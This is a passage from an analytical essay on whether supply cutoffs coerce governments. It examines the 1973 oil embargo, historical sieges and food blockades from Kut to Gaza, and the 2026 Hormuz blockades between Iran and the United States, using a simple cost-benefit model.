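- By January 1, completing the first disengagement would be enough.

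Egypt and Israel signed that agreement on January 18. The Saudis then told Washington that other Arab governments would not lift the embargo until Israel had also begun to disengage from Syria. They lifted it anyway on March 18, more than two months before Israel and Syria reached an agreement and while Israel still held most of the occupied land.

The war made the largest demand even harder to meet because it changed where Israel got its oil. When an Arab blockade of the Red Sea stopped deliveries from Iran, Israel began using oil from the Sinai, which it had captured from Egypt. The CIA's *International Oil Developments* of January 11, 1974, estimated that replacing this oil would cost more than $300 million a year at the new prices. In terms of the earlier test, the price rise had increased V, the value to Israel of the land that the producers wanted it to give up.

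Many people nevertheless saw the embargo as a success. Licklider notes that Klaus Knorr, a scholar of economic power, listed the oil crisis among four successful cases of economic coercion, though Knorr doubted that the embargo itself had achieved much. President Anwar Sadat of Egypt said oil had worked as political pressure because it was used flexibly, according to a March 1974 report that Dawn (2024) reprinted. American officials treated the end of the embargo as something to bargain for. In the State Department's *Transcript of a Telephone Conversation*, Kissinger told President Nixon that both sides had always understood that the embargo would end with disengagement.

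Licklider thinks American policy would have been much the same without the embargo. Washington already favored a negotiated settlement, and the war had raised fears of a clash with the Soviet Union. He is probably right about the substance of the policy, but the embargo may have made the talks more urgent. Kissinger (1974), in *Arab Lifting of the Oil Embargo*, told Nixon that an embargo could not speed up diplomacy. His claim is weak evidence, because he wrote in the same memo that he did not want any Arab government to think another embargo would work.

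By the standard of Pape's recount, the embargo obtained statements that were easy to make but failed on its major demands. It may also have hastened a limited withdrawal that Washington already wanted.

### What the producers gained and lost

At first the producers made money. A seller who ships 15 percent less oil breaks even if the price rises by about 18 percent, and the price of Saudi crude rose by more than 200 percent. The Saudi government's revenue rose from $1.77 to $7.01 per barrel. The CIA expected Saudi oil revenue to rise from $5.5 billion in 1973 to almost $20 billion in 1974, even if Arab output stayed 15 percent below its September level.

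Few senders profit from an embargo as the oil producers did in 1973. Licklider calls this effect quite unusual and thinks it unlikely to recur. Germany, for example, would have lost money from the first day of a ban on Russian gas.

Even when production cuts were profitable, each producer could earn more by leaving them to others. Suppose ten countries each sell 100 barrels at $10, and cutting total output by a tenth raises the price to $15. A country that joins in the cuts earns $1,350, while one that keeps selling all its oil earns $1,500. Iran kept selling, and the CIA expected Iran's revenue to quadruple. Iraq joined the embargo on the United States and the Netherlands, which affected only 3 percent of Iraqi exports. But it ignored the production cuts because it needed the money.

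The producers also disagreed about when to end the embargo. In January, Faisal decided to lift it at once, whatever the other Arab governments did. A day later his oil minister said the decision needed their approval. In February the Saudis reported that Syria, Kuwait, Algeria and Abu Dhabi wanted to wait, while Egypt wanted to end it immediately. When seven countries lifted the embargo, Libya and Syria refused to join them, and Algeria called its own decision provisional.

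These divisions made Saudi promises harder to believe, which lowered q in the earlier test. The United States had helped deliver the disengagement the Saudis asked for, but the embargo continued for two more months. Kissinger told Nixon that if Faisal could not deliver, "we should make them pay for it." The American defense secretary had also publicly raised the possibility of using force if the embargo crippled industrial countries, so the producers had to consider the risk of military action as well as their sales.

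The largest cost came years later, because high prices gave buyers a reason to use less oil and look for it elsewhere. William Simon, the American energy chief, told senators that "the Arabs did us a favor with their embargo" by prompting that search, according to JTA's *Energy Officials Thank Arabs*. Congress approved a pipeline from Alaska's oil fields in November 1973, and by 1985 Britain and Norway were producing more than 3 million barrels a day from the North Sea. Power stations switched to coal and nuclear energy, and American cars used less fuel.

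OPEC's share of world oil production fell from about half in 1973 to less than a third in 1985. Saudi Arabia tried to support the price by producing less, and its output fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to under 4 million in 1985. The price collapsed in 1986 anyway. High prices caused most of these losses, and the embargo itself caused little. The Iranian revolution had more than doubled prices again in 1979 and 1980. But buyers who remembered 1973 also had a political reason to buy oil from safer places.

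### How long a sender can keep going

A sender should be willing to continue a cutoff until its own total cost roughly equals the value of the concession. If the concession is worth 12 times the sender's monthly cost, the sender should give up after a year at the latest. A target that knows this and can last 18 months has little reason to concede.

A coalition can keep up the pressure only as long as its least patient member whose departure would restore the supply. Suppose that three countries each value the concession at 12 but lose 1, 2 and 4 a month. They could last 12, 6 and 3 months before their losses matched its value. If the third country can fill the gap by itself, the pressure lasts only three months, however determined the other two are. In 1973 the shortage continued despite Iraq's refusal to cut output, because the other producers' cuts were much larger. Saudi Arabia, the largest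 Arab producer, could have ended most of the shortage alone.

If the coalition has agreed to lift the cutoff together, its most demanding member can keep it in place after the target has done what the others wanted. A claim that a group of suppliers will force a concession therefore needs an estimate of how long the weakest member it can't do without can keep up the cutoff, and some reason to believe that the most demanding member would accept the deal.

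## Examine near-complete isolation: sieges and food blockades

In 1973 the Arab producers could not keep oil from their main targets, and people can postpone driving more easily than eating. A siege or food blockade comes closer to removing both limits. If cutting off supplies can ever make a society obey, it should do so when almost no food gets through.

A siege or food blockade can end in four ways. The defenders may surrender the place, a government may change its policy, outsiders may get supplies in, or people may die in large numbers without anyone conceding. Some cases combine several of these.

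| Case | Isolation | Outcome | What happened just before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kut, 1915–1916 | Nearly 5 months | Surrender of the place | Relief forces failed and food ran out |
| Germany, 1914–1918 | More than 4 years, tightening | Mass death, no concession before defeat | Defeat on the battlefield |
| Leningrad, 1941–1944 | About 29 months | Mass death, no surrender | The Soviet army drove the Germans back |
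| West Berlin, 1948–1949 | Nearly 11 months | Relief from outside | The airlift passed 8,000 tons a day |
| Biafra, 1967–1970 | About 30 months | Mass death, then surrender | A Nigerian offensive |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2022–2023 | 9 months | Surrender of the place | A one-day assault |
| El Fasher, 2024–2025 | About 18 months | Mass death and capture | The army withdrew during an assault |
| Gaza, 2025 | 11 weeks of closure, then restrictions | Famine, partial relief, then a ceasefire | An Israeli offensive and foreign pressure on both sides |

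Eight well-known cases can't establish a success rate, and there is no standard count of sieges like those for sanctions. A project at West Point, the US military academy, aimed to build a database of medieval sieges to find out how long the average siege lasted, what share failed, and how contemporaries explained the results. Even a complete count would be skewed by the selection effect, because towns that surrendered at the first threat left fewer records.

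### Why a garrison may give in

Hunger can force a besieged place to surrender. In December 1915 Ottoman troops surrounded a British and Indian force at Kut, in what is now Iraq. Several attempts to relieve it failed, and about 13,000 men surrendered in April 1916 when their food was nearly gone.

The conditions at Kut suited coercion unusually well. The commander was inside the town and had to feed the same troops he needed to defend it. The demand was clear, and he could end the siege with one order. Surrendering the town did not require Britain to give up the war, and Britain fought on. Conditions are less favorable for coercing a national government that controls farms, has an army between itself and the enemy, and can decide who eats.

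### The blockade of Germany

When war began in 1914, Britain and France closed the sea routes to Germany, at first only to military goods and from March 1915 to all trade. A German commission estimated that the country had imported about 20 percent of its calories and 42 percent of its fats. It concluded that Germany could hold out for many years by changing its diet.

The Allies needed about three years, and the help of the largest neutral supplier, the United States, to isolate Germany almost completely. At first, many goods still reached Germany through neutral countries. Kramer (2020), in *Naval Blockade (of Germany)*, reports that exports from New York to Germany fell from $90.7 million to $5.8 million in about a year, while those to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose from $20 million to $104 million. Dutch farmers sold their own food to Germany and replaced it with imports. The German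 chancellor privately admitted that without supplies from neutral countries Germany would have lost the war in early 1916. The Allies then pressed the neutrals to limit this trade, and the United States, after entering the war, imposed an almost total embargo on the Netherlands in July 1917. By 1918 German imports had fallen to a fifth of their prewar volume.

German civilians suffered most during the "turnip winter" of 1916–1917, when potatoes ran short and people ate turnips meant for animals. The ordinary fat ration was 100 grams a week in 1917 and 70 grams in 1918. Estimates of civilian deaths from hunger and related disease run from 478,500 to 800,000. In December 1918, the German health office put the number at 762,796 and blamed the blockade for all of them. The British official history also gave a figure above 750,000 (Cundy 2015, *Britain's Hunger Blockade of Germany, 1914-1919*).

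Kramer argues that German decisions probably reduced the food supply more than the Allies did. Two thirds of the men working in agriculture joined the army, which also took the farms' horses. In Westphalia, the area planted with wheat and potatoes fell by almost a third. Official price limits led farmers to hoard food or sell it illegally, so cities went hungry while the countryside ate fairly well.

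The fat ration supports part of this argument. Before the war Germany produced about 1.1 million tons of fats and oils a year, or roughly 320 grams a week for each of its 67 million people. A weekly ration of 70 to 100 grams is too far below that for the loss of imported fat to be the whole explanation. The comparison exaggerates the domestic failure, because some of the home-produced fat came from animals raised on imported feed, and soldiers, farmers and heavy laborers got more than the ordinary ration. Kramer also separates the naval blockade from the Allies' refusal to sell their own goods to an enemy. That distinction matters in naval history, but both measures helped cut off Germany's imports.

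Historians also disagree about whether hunger ended the war. *The British Blockade During World War I* argues that the blockade played a significant role in making the German military seek peace, and quotes the historian Eric Osborne, who considered economic pressure Britain's greatest contribution to victory. The timing supports Kramer's view that the Allies won on the battlefield. Germans had more calories in 1918 than during the turnip winter, even though the blockade was by then almost total. When the high command asked for an armistice in autumn 1918, its armies were retreating and running short of fuel, lubricants and rubber, but combat troops had not suffered serious malnutrition. The blockade therefore helped defeat Germany mainly by weakening its army, and civilian hunger did much less to change German leaders' minds.

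After the armistice, the Allies did use food to win a concession. In March 1919 Germany agreed to hand over most of its merchant ships in return for food deliveries. The demand was limited, the food was ready to ship, and Germany could no longer fight. The Allies kept the rest of the blockade in place until July, after Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles. They had also threatened to invade if Germany refused to sign, so the blockade was not the only pressure on it.

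Germany tried the same weapon against Britain. In December 1916 Admiral Holtzendorff, chief of the naval staff, predicted that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would produce hunger and riots and force Britain to seek peace within about five months. Submarines sank an average of almost 630,000 tons a month in the first four months, close to his forecast, but Britain didn't seek peace. It rationed food, plowed up more land and grouped merchant ships into escorted convoys, in which 99 percent of ships arrived safely. The campaign also helped to bring the United States into the war, and American cooperation then tightened the blockade of Germany.

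### Getting supplies in: Leningrad, West Berlin and Biafra

German and Finnish forces cut Leningrad's land routes in September 1941. At the worst point that winter, office workers, dependents and children received 125 grams of poor-quality bread a day. Most estimates of civilian deaths fall between 800,000 and a little over a million. Trucks brought food across frozen Lake Ladoga and carried more than half a million people out, which left fewer people to feed.

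The siege of Leningrad, often cited as proof of how much a population can endure, is weak evidence about whether hunger can coerce. Hitler had decided to refuse a surrender if the city offered one, because Germany did not want to feed the city's people. Giving in would therefore not have brought them relief.

In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin, where more than two million people lived. It wanted the United States, Britain and France to drop their plans for a West German state or leave the city. Over 15 months the three countries' aircraft delivered about 2.3 million tons of supplies, mostly coal, which averaged about 5,000 tons a day, or roughly two kilograms a person. West Berliners also got some food and fuel from the surrounding Soviet zone. The Soviet government lifted the blockade in May 1949 in return for little more than a meeting of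 foreign ministers and an end to Western restrictions on trade with the East.

The Berlin airlift succeeded because the Soviet air force harassed the planes but did not shoot them down. The Soviets could have closed this last route only by risking war with the United States. Complete isolation can therefore depend as much on how far the sender will go to stop rescuers as on geography.

Biafra received far less aid than Berlin. After it broke away from Nigeria in 1967, Nigeria blockaded it, then captured its last port in 1968. Estimates of deaths, mostly from hunger and disease, range from about 500,000 to 3 million. Church groups flew in about 60,000 tons of aid, landing at night to avoid attack. Over 500 nights, for perhaps five million people, that was about 25 grams per person per day, while Berlin's planners had allowed about 650 grams per person for food alone. The Red Cross flew in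 additional aid, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

Both sides also obstructed relief. Nigeria insisted on inspecting shipments, and Biafra's leader, Odumegwu Ojukwu, rejected a supervised land corridor, partly because he feared the Nigerian army would use it to attack. Photographs of starving children won Biafra sympathy and money abroad, which may have encouraged its leaders to hold out. The famine was at its worst in 1968, but Biafra didn't surrender until January 1970, days after a Nigerian offensive broke its defenses.

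### Nagorno-Karabakh

Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside Azerbaijan that ethnic Armenians governed, depended on a single road to Armenia through the Lachin corridor. Azerbaijanis who described themselves as environmental protesters blocked the road in December 2022. Azerbaijan set up a checkpoint there in April 2023 and stopped almost all supplies from mid-June. It denied imposing a blockade, said it was preventing arms smuggling, and offered to send food by another road, through the town of Aghdam. It also wanted the local Armenian government to dissolve itself and accept Azerbaijani rule.

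The local leaders refused deliveries along the Aghdam road for weeks because they saw them as a step toward absorption by Azerbaijan, but accepted them in September. They probably made this concession because of hunger, but they still did not dissolve their government. Azerbaijan attacked on September 19, and the leaders agreed to disarm within about a day. More than 100,000 people, nearly the whole Armenian population, then fled.

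Azerbaijan's nine-month blockade had won a change of supply route, but it took a day of fighting to win the territory. The blockade had left the defenders short of fuel and food, which may have shortened the battle. But they were also heavily outgunned, and neither Armenia nor the Russian peacekeepers in the region came to their defense.

### El Fasher

El Fasher was the Sudanese army's last stronghold in Darfur, in western Sudan. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the army, besieged it from the spring of 2024. Sudan Tribune's *El Fasher faces imminent attack as RSF deadline expires Wednesday* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the RSF gave the defenders 48 hours to surrender, and the defenders vowed to fight. The RSF later promised good treatment to fighters who left. According to Sudan Tribune, a spokesman for the defenders replied that the RSF had killed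 or abused people who tried to flee.

The report of the UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026), based partly on interviews with survivors, describes how the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) stopped food trucks, attacked markets and communal kitchens, and enclosed El Fasher with more than 31 kilometers of earth walls. Residents ate animal feed and, when that was gone, animal skins. *Sudan* (2025), a report by the IPC, the international system for classifying hunger, confirmed famine in El Fasher and in Kadugli, another besieged town, as of September 2025. The IPC generally classifies an area as in famine when at least 20 percent of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 percent of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in 10,000 die each day from hunger alone or combined with disease.

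The defenders did not accept the RSF's terms even then. The army received orders to withdraw on October 24, as attacks intensified, and the RSF entered two days later. Its fighters killed people in homes, in hospitals and on the roads out. Hunger had left residents weaker and less able to escape, according to the UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan, but the RSF took the city by assault.

The mission also concluded that the RSF had imposed conditions meant to destroy the Zaghawa and Fur communities. If so, the siege was only partly an attempt at coercion, and the defenders were right to set q very low. In July 2026 the mission found that the RSF had committed genocide and the war crime of starvation, according to Daily Dispatch's *UN probe finds Sudan forces’ actions constitute genocide* (2026). To Vima's *UN Probe Says RSF Committed Genocide in Sudan* reports that the RSF denies abuses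 and says its opponents invented the allegations.

A year after its capture, El Fasher was largely abandoned. EconoTimes' *Amnesty Says Aid Access Remains Limited in El Fasher* (2026) cites Amnesty International figures showing that aid groups counted fewer than 70,000 people there, down from more than a million before the war. Amnesty International's *Sudan* (2026) describes continuing detention and torture, limited aid and a high risk of child malnutrition. By July, RSF forces had also surrounded another large city, El Obeid, according to ICTJ's *UN Probe Finds Mass Killings, Gang Rapes by Sudan’s RSF* (2026).

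### Gaza

On March 2, 2025, Israel stopped all goods from entering Gaza, where about 2.1 million people live. The first phase of a ceasefire with Hamas, the armed group that governed the territory, had just expired. Israel said it wanted Hamas to accept an American proposal to extend the ceasefire and release more hostages. It also accused Hamas of seizing aid and profiting from it. Hamas wanted to move to the agreed second phase, which was meant to end the war and bring a full Israeli withdrawal.

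Hamas did not accept the extension during the 11 weeks of closure, although it released one Israeli-American hostage after talks with the United States. Israel began allowing in limited supplies on May 19, by which time the risk of losing foreign support had become a constraint. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that even friendly foreign politicians had warned him they could not support Israel if there were images of mass starvation.

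The IPC confirmed famine in the area around Gaza City in August, a finding Israel rejected. More food entered after international pressure (deHahn, 2026, *Famine warnings return to Gaza*). In October Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire. Hamas released its 20 remaining living hostages, and in exchange Israel freed nearly 2,000 Palestinian prisoners and detainees and partially withdrew.

Hunger may have contributed to that agreement, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the many other pressures. Israel had launched a new ground offensive in Gaza City in September. The United States was pressing Israel to stop the war, and Qatar, Egypt and Turkey were pressing Hamas. If Hamas was seizing aid, as Israel claimed, its fighters would have been among the last to go hungry. Cutting off aid might then have reduced the group's income, but it would have been a poor way to make its leaders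 feel the shortage.

Conditions improved after the ceasefire. An IPC analysis in July 2026 attributed the gains to less fighting and more aid (Arab News, *Food insecurity has improved in Gaza, but the gains are fragile*, 2026). COGAT, the Israeli military body that oversees aid to Gaza, rejected the analysis as flawed and pointed to the volume of deliveries (Halabi, *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?*, 2026).

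The recovery is now in doubt. In October bakeries were closing for lack of flour, according to deHahn. *La ONU alerta* (Elia, 2026) reports a UN warning at the end of November that 67 percent of Gaza's people would remain in a food crisis. The World Food Programme's *Winter Hits Gaza Hard as Food and Shelter Aid Runs Short* reports that 1.4 million people face acute hunger and attributes this to both restrictions on access and a lack of money for aid. The present level of hunger therefore can't be attributed to Israeli restrictions alone.

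### The law on starvation

International law prohibits starving civilians as a method of warfare. States wrote the ban into two 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions, one for wars between states and one for civil wars, and the International Committee of the Red Cross considers it binding on all parties to a conflict. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes deliberate starvation of civilians a war crime in wars between states. A 2019 amendment extends this to civil wars for the states that ratify it.

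Armies may still besiege enemy soldiers. A naval blockade can also be lawful, but not if its sole purpose is to starve civilians. The rules in force in 1914 were weaker, and Kramer judges that the Allied blockade broke the spirit of international law but not its letter.

### What isolation adds to leverage

Isolation mainly raises H, the harm to the whole population, and makes that harm more certain. It removes other suppliers, limits smuggling and means the target's stocks will run out by a foreseeable date. It does much less to raise s, the rulers' share of the harm. Suppose a tighter blockade raises H from 100 to 400, but the government feeds its officials and soldiers first, so s falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The rulers' direct loss stays at 2.

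Hunger can still threaten rulers by raising p, the added risk of losing power. Bread shortages helped to bring down the Russian tsar in March 1917, after soldiers sent to control the crowds joined them. But Russia had been a major food exporter, and the shortages came mostly from failing transport, conscription and poor rationing. The new government also kept fighting Germany, so the tsar's fall did not immediately give Germany what it wanted.

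Starving a civilian population can also make conceding less attractive. People who have watched an enemy do this have good reason to doubt that surrender will save them, which lowers q. The demands in these cases also often concerned territory or political survival, so V was high from the start.

Force produced most of the large outcomes here, judging by the timing test from Pape's recount. Hunger weakened several of the losers before the final attack, so a food blockade is useful to an army that is ready to attack. This does not show that a sender can use a blockade instead of an army.

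A claim about a siege should therefore specify what the target has to give up. An isolated garrison with no hope of relief will probably surrender when its food runs out, if it expects to survive captivity. For a government that can still feed its army, the low starting estimates of success for major demands still fit better, even when a forecast of mass hunger is correct.

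## Judge a live case: the two Hormuz blockades of 2026

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Before this year, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through it, roughly a fifth of what the world uses and a quarter of what it ships by sea, along with a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas. Now Iran attacks ships that cross the strait without its permission, and the United States stops ships from using Iran's ports. Each government is both a sender and a target, so every step of the assessment applies twice.

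| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 28 | The United States and Israel attack Iran and kill its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei |
| March 4 | Iran declares the strait closed |
| April 8 | A ceasefire begins, but Iran keeps restricting passage |
| April 13 | After talks fail, the United States blockades Iranian ports |
| June 17–18 | The two presidents sign a memorandum, and the United States lifts its blockade |
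| July 8 | The truce collapses after Iranian attacks on merchant ships |
| July 14 | The United States blockades Iranian ports again |
| Early December | Both cutoffs are in force |

Accounts differ slightly on these dates. Some count the closure from February 28, when Iran's Revolutionary Guards began warning ships away. President Trump announced the second American blockade on July 13, a day before the navy began to enforce it. The United States has blockaded Iran for almost seven months, not counting the gap in the summer.

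### Iran's closure of the strait

Iran's threat to close the strait failed to deter the attack. American military chiefs had warned Trump beforehand that Iran might carry out the threat. He told his team that Iran would probably capitulate first, and that the military could reopen the strait if Iran didn't. Iran did not capitulate, and nine months later ships still cross at great risk.

Tanker traffic immediately fell almost to zero, and Brent crude passed $100 a barrel on March 8 and peaked at $126. In April the U.S. Energy Information Administration forecast an average of $96 for 2026, up from $69 in 2025. But Iran could not aim the shortage at its attackers any better than the Arab producers could in 1973. In 2024, 84 percent of the crude that passed through the strait went to Asia, so the pressure reached American voters mainly through the world price.

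Iran soon began letting some ships through, including those from China, India and Pakistan, and reportedly charged up to $2 million per passage. That is only $1 a barrel for a supertanker carrying 2 million barrels, which many buyers would gladly pay. Insuring against the danger costs far more. *Iran Calls the Blockade an Act of War. Now It's Testing It* (2026), from the newsletter Global Rift, reports an American navy official's unverified figure of up to $64 million to insure one crossing, or $32 a barrel.

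By mid-October oil exporters had largely worked around the closure. According to the data company Kpler, Middle Eastern exports averaged more than 24 million barrels a day, compared with 23.3 million before the war, even though Iran was exporting almost no crude. About 14 million went through the strait or changed ships just outside it. Kpler puts that at 82 percent of the pre-war flow, which implies that about 17 million barrels a day went through before the war. The more familiar pre-war figure of 20 million probably includes more kinds of oil product.

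The other routes carried the difference between these flows and the totals, which was about 6 million barrels a day before the war and 10 million in October. The increase of 4 million more than offset the 3 million still missing from the strait. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) could reroute oil because they have pipelines to ports outside the strait, but Qatar has no such route for its gas.

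The recovery has since weakened. EconoTimes' *Iran Moves an Estimated 180 Energy Cargoes Around U.S. Blockade* links to an early December estimate by the oil analyst Rory Johnston that 10 to 12 million barrels a day were passing through the strait. Dominican Republic Post's *Why are attacks intensifying in the Strait of Hormuz and what’s next?* (2026) reports that crossings fell from 131 to 107 in the last full week of November. It also reports that the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, has counted at least 150 incidents involving commercial ships since the war began, 35 of them in October.

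Iran says the strait is closed, while US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs the American blockade, says more than 4,000 commercial ships have crossed under its protection. The oil figures support neither a full closure nor a return to normal.

### What the June memorandum gave each side

NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) reproduces the 14-point document. Axios' *READ* (2026) has the version an American official read to reporters, and the two match on every important point.

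The United States agreed to start lifting its blockade immediately, to finish within 30 days, and to issue waivers so that Iran could sell oil. It also agreed to release frozen Iranian funds through a procedure the two sides would negotiate. An end to all sanctions and a reconstruction plan of at least $300 billion had to wait for a final deal, which the two sides had 60 days to reach.

In return, Iran agreed to let commercial ships pass free of charge "for 60 days only," which left room for tolls later. It repeated its promise not to build nuclear weapons and agreed to leave its nuclear program as it stood during the talks. It also accepted that inspectors would at least supervise the dilution of its enriched uranium, though the details and whether Iran could enrich more were left for the final deal.

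Before the war the strait was open and there was no American blockade, so the exchange mostly undid what the two sides had done since February. Iran's clearest net gain was the right to sell oil freely. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that by granting it, the US gave up a major source of leverage at the start of the talks, whereas the 2015 agreement lifted oil sanctions only at the end. The gain was less secure than it looked, because the memorandum said the waivers would last until sanctions ended, but the license the US Treasury issued ran for 60 days, according to Graeber, in *U.S. Temporarily Okays Iranian Oil Sales, Exports Amid Peace Talks*.

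The closure probably helped Iran get these terms, because reopening the strait was the main thing it had to offer. The closure would therefore count as a partial success under Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's generous scoring, but it would get no credit under Pape's rules because both sides were also using or threatening force.

The deal lasted three weeks, and its collapse gave each government a reason to distrust the other's promises. It covered Lebanon, but Israel kept striking there. On June 20 Iran said it had closed the strait again, which the American military denied. A week later a shipping center that the US Navy oversees announced a wider route close to Oman, which made it easier for ships to avoid Iranian control. Iran then attacked several ships.

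### The American blockade

Some ships got through the first blockade at the start. By April 20 the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List had counted at least 26 vessels that had passed the American line in either direction, including 11 tankers leaving with Iranian cargo. The National (2026) cites the tracking firm Vortexa's count of at least 34 Iran-linked tankers and gas carriers, and reports that a flotilla had brought about 9 million barrels to market. That is roughly half of what Iran would normally have exported in the time. The counts differ, presumably because ships that hide their positions are hard to find, but neither fits CENTCOM's early statements that no ship had broken through.

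CENTCOM says it turned back 94 ships by May 22 and another 135 between July 14 and October 10. These figures leave out any ships the navy missed. In July, when Trump called the blockade "like a steel wall," Argus Media's *Iranian vessels violate blockade, transit Hormuz* (2026) reported tracking data that contradicted him.

Leakage of crude nevertheless fell sharply. Hilotin reports in *Iran oil exports collapse* that Iranian oil exports dropped 89 percent under the first blockade. In August, during the second, the governor of Iran's central bank said oil exports had effectively ceased. By September the Wall Street Journal had found that no new crude was leaving the Gulf and that Iran was selling oil already at sea. Sanctions usually leak more as traders learn to evade them, but a warship can stop a tanker however profitable its cargo is.

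Iran still gets smaller cargoes out. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran evades Hormuz blockade exporting oil over land, sea* summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation that found more than 180 shipments of cooking gas, fuels, bitumen and petrochemicals, worth about $1 billion. According to The Yeshiva World's *BLOCKADE EVASION*, the total covers both blockades, and ships unloaded at least 71 of the cargoes in the UAE. *Exclusive-Iran ships some LPG, jet fuel despite US blockade, data shows* (Dalatey and Saul, 2026) reports that Iran hid such cargoes among other producers' ship-to-ship transfers off Oman. Iran also sends oil to Iraq by truck and to Russia across the Caspian Sea.

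Stephen N R, in *US challenges Iran over Hormuz blockade*, compares the $1 billion in fuel cargoes with the $48 billion that Iran earned from crude and condensate, a very light oil, in 2025. Because the fuel figure covers only seven months, it is fairer to compare it with seven months of crude and condensate sales. At the 2025 rate those would be about $28 billion, so the fuel cargoes equal roughly 4 percent of that. Even that share overstates how well Iran did, because it sold fuel before the war too.

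### How much Iran has lost

Most estimates of Iran's losses come from the American side. Trump claimed in April that the blockade was costing Iran $500 million a day. The Pentagon put the losses at $4.8 billion by May 1, or about $270 million a day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That total equals roughly $90 for each of the 53 million barrels then stuck on tankers in the Gulf, though some of that oil was only delayed.

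When the first blockade ended, Iran rushed to export its oil. Washington Examiner's *Iran shipped $6 billion worth of oil products before US blockade* (2026) cites an estimate by TankerTrackers, a research firm, that Iran shipped more than 80 million barrels in 26 days. The Jerusalem Post reports that The Wall Street Journal estimated about 70 million barrels, worth $5 billion to $6 billion. EPRINC, an energy research group, puts Iran's recent exports at about 2 million barrels a day, so it would normally have shipped 52 million in 26 days. The extra 18 to 28 million barrels recovered perhaps $2 billion of the earlier loss.

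CENTCOM now says the blockade has prevented $33 billion of oil exports. Over nearly seven months, at 2 million barrels a day, that implies a price of about $80 a barrel, which is plausible. A reasonable estimate of the loss, excluding sales that were only delayed, is about $30 billion, equal to more than 60 percent of Iran's crude revenue in 2025.

In mid-February Iran had tripled its exports and drawn down its stored oil, which left room in its tanks for oil it could not ship during the blockade. Argus Media estimates that Iran's output fell by only 130,000 barrels a day in April, to 2.95 million, although a Washington analyst had warned that the blockade could permanently damage Iran's wells unless it ended by April 26. Argus also reports that Iran still had storage for just over a month. The break in the summer then gave Iran another stock of oil to sell abroad, most of which is now gone.

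Replacing imports has been harder. *Iran's economy faces another blockade* (Ma 2026) describes how red tape and gridlock slow trade by land. Inflation had reached 70 percent by September, and the currency has fallen to record lows. Global Rift reports that the government began rationing subsidized bread in November. Bombing and older sanctions caused part of this hardship.

### Why the damage has not produced a settlement

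On April 28, Trump said Iran had described itself as being in a "state of collapse," according to Iran International. More than seven months later, Iran still refuses to reopen the strait on American terms. Mohsen Rezaei, who heads its Supreme National Security Council, says the strait will stay closed until the United States meets seven conditions, including lifting sanctions and guaranteeing that it won't attack again.

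Iran's leaders have good reason to think q, the chance that conceding would bring relief, is very low. The United States left the 2015 agreement and killed their previous leader, and this year's memorandum failed within weeks. V is also high if they believe that accepting the present arrangement would give the United States lasting control of the strait. Less is known about how much of the hardship reaches them. CENTCOM says the blockade has strained the Revolutionary Guards' finances and interrupted pay to allied armed groups abroad. If that is true, the pressure is reaching people who matter to the government, but the bread limits fall on ordinary households.

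Two blockades also make a settlement harder, because whichever side concedes first gives up a weapon. Suppose Iran would lose 10 from the continuing blockade and thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the United States would keep its word. Accepting a deal would then save Iran an expected 6. If it values what it must give up at 3 and counts the risk of further demands as a loss of 2, it should accept, because the gain of 6 exceeds the total loss of 5. But if Iran has to reopen the strait first, it would face those demands without its best means of resisting them. The loss from that risk might then rise to 4, bringing the total to 7, and Iran should refuse.

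The United States faces the same problem. Qatar has proposed that the blockade end on one day and the strait reopen on the next, but each side wants the other to act first. The plan in the June memorandum was better in principle because it tied the easing of the blockade to the share of normal traffic that Iran restored, so neither side had to give up everything at once.

Iran may also use force instead of waiting. The Jerusalem Post's *Three oil tankers sink in Hormuz* reports that a Revolutionary Guards naval official said Iran would soon act on plans to counter the blockade. On November 30 Rezaei called the blockade an act of war and named American-owned AI data centers in the Gulf as targets if fighting resumed. According to Global Rift, he told CNN that Iran could now reach the core of the American economy. The threat is credible because Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centers in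 the UAE and Bahrain in March, but attacking data centers would invite another round of bombing.

Each cutoff has also hurt the country imposing it. Iran lost little from the closure at first because it kept exporting. Its oil minister says it sold $11.5 billion of oil during the war, but the American blockade then stopped most of that trade. More than 10,000 American personnel enforced the blockade on its first day, and the US oil reserve is now at its lowest in more than four decades. *Iran turns Strait of Hormuz into Washington’s biggest dilemma* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, links high energy prices to the Republicans' defeat in November's congressional elections. Even if that link is real, Trump has kept the blockade in place since the elections.

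### Scoring the two cutoffs

The ratings below show whether each factor currently helps or hurts the sender.

| Factor | Iran's closure of the strait | American blockade of Iranian ports |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Hurts: seven conditions, including an end to sanctions | Mixed: reopening the strait is a limited demand, but nuclear limits are a large one |
| Damage | Helps: a severe price shock, though it fell on many countries outside the war | Helps: about $30 billion in blocked oil sales |
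| Substitution | Mixed: other routes gained 4 million barrels of oil a day, but Qatar's gas has none | Helps: land and Caspian routes can't replace the ports |
| Leakage | Hurts: well over half the usual oil still crosses | Helps: crude has nearly stopped, and fuel earns about 4 percent of normal crude revenue |
| Preparation | Mixed: importers had stocks, but the American reserve is low | Mixed: Iran's stored oil bought months and is running out |
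| Politics | Mixed: American voters feel the price, but policy has not changed | Hurts: households bear much of the cost, and Iran's leaders distrust American promises |
| Sender's cost | Hurts: it brought on the American blockade | Mixed: bearable so far, with a growing risk of war |

The American blockade has done more damage and leaked less than almost any modern sanctions, but so far it has not won the large concessions. Lasting limits on Iran's nuclear program are a major demand, so a 5 to 15 percent chance of success is still a reasonable starting estimate, and the heavy damage raises it by perhaps five points. A simple exchange of open ports for an open strait is much more likely, since both governments accepted one in June.

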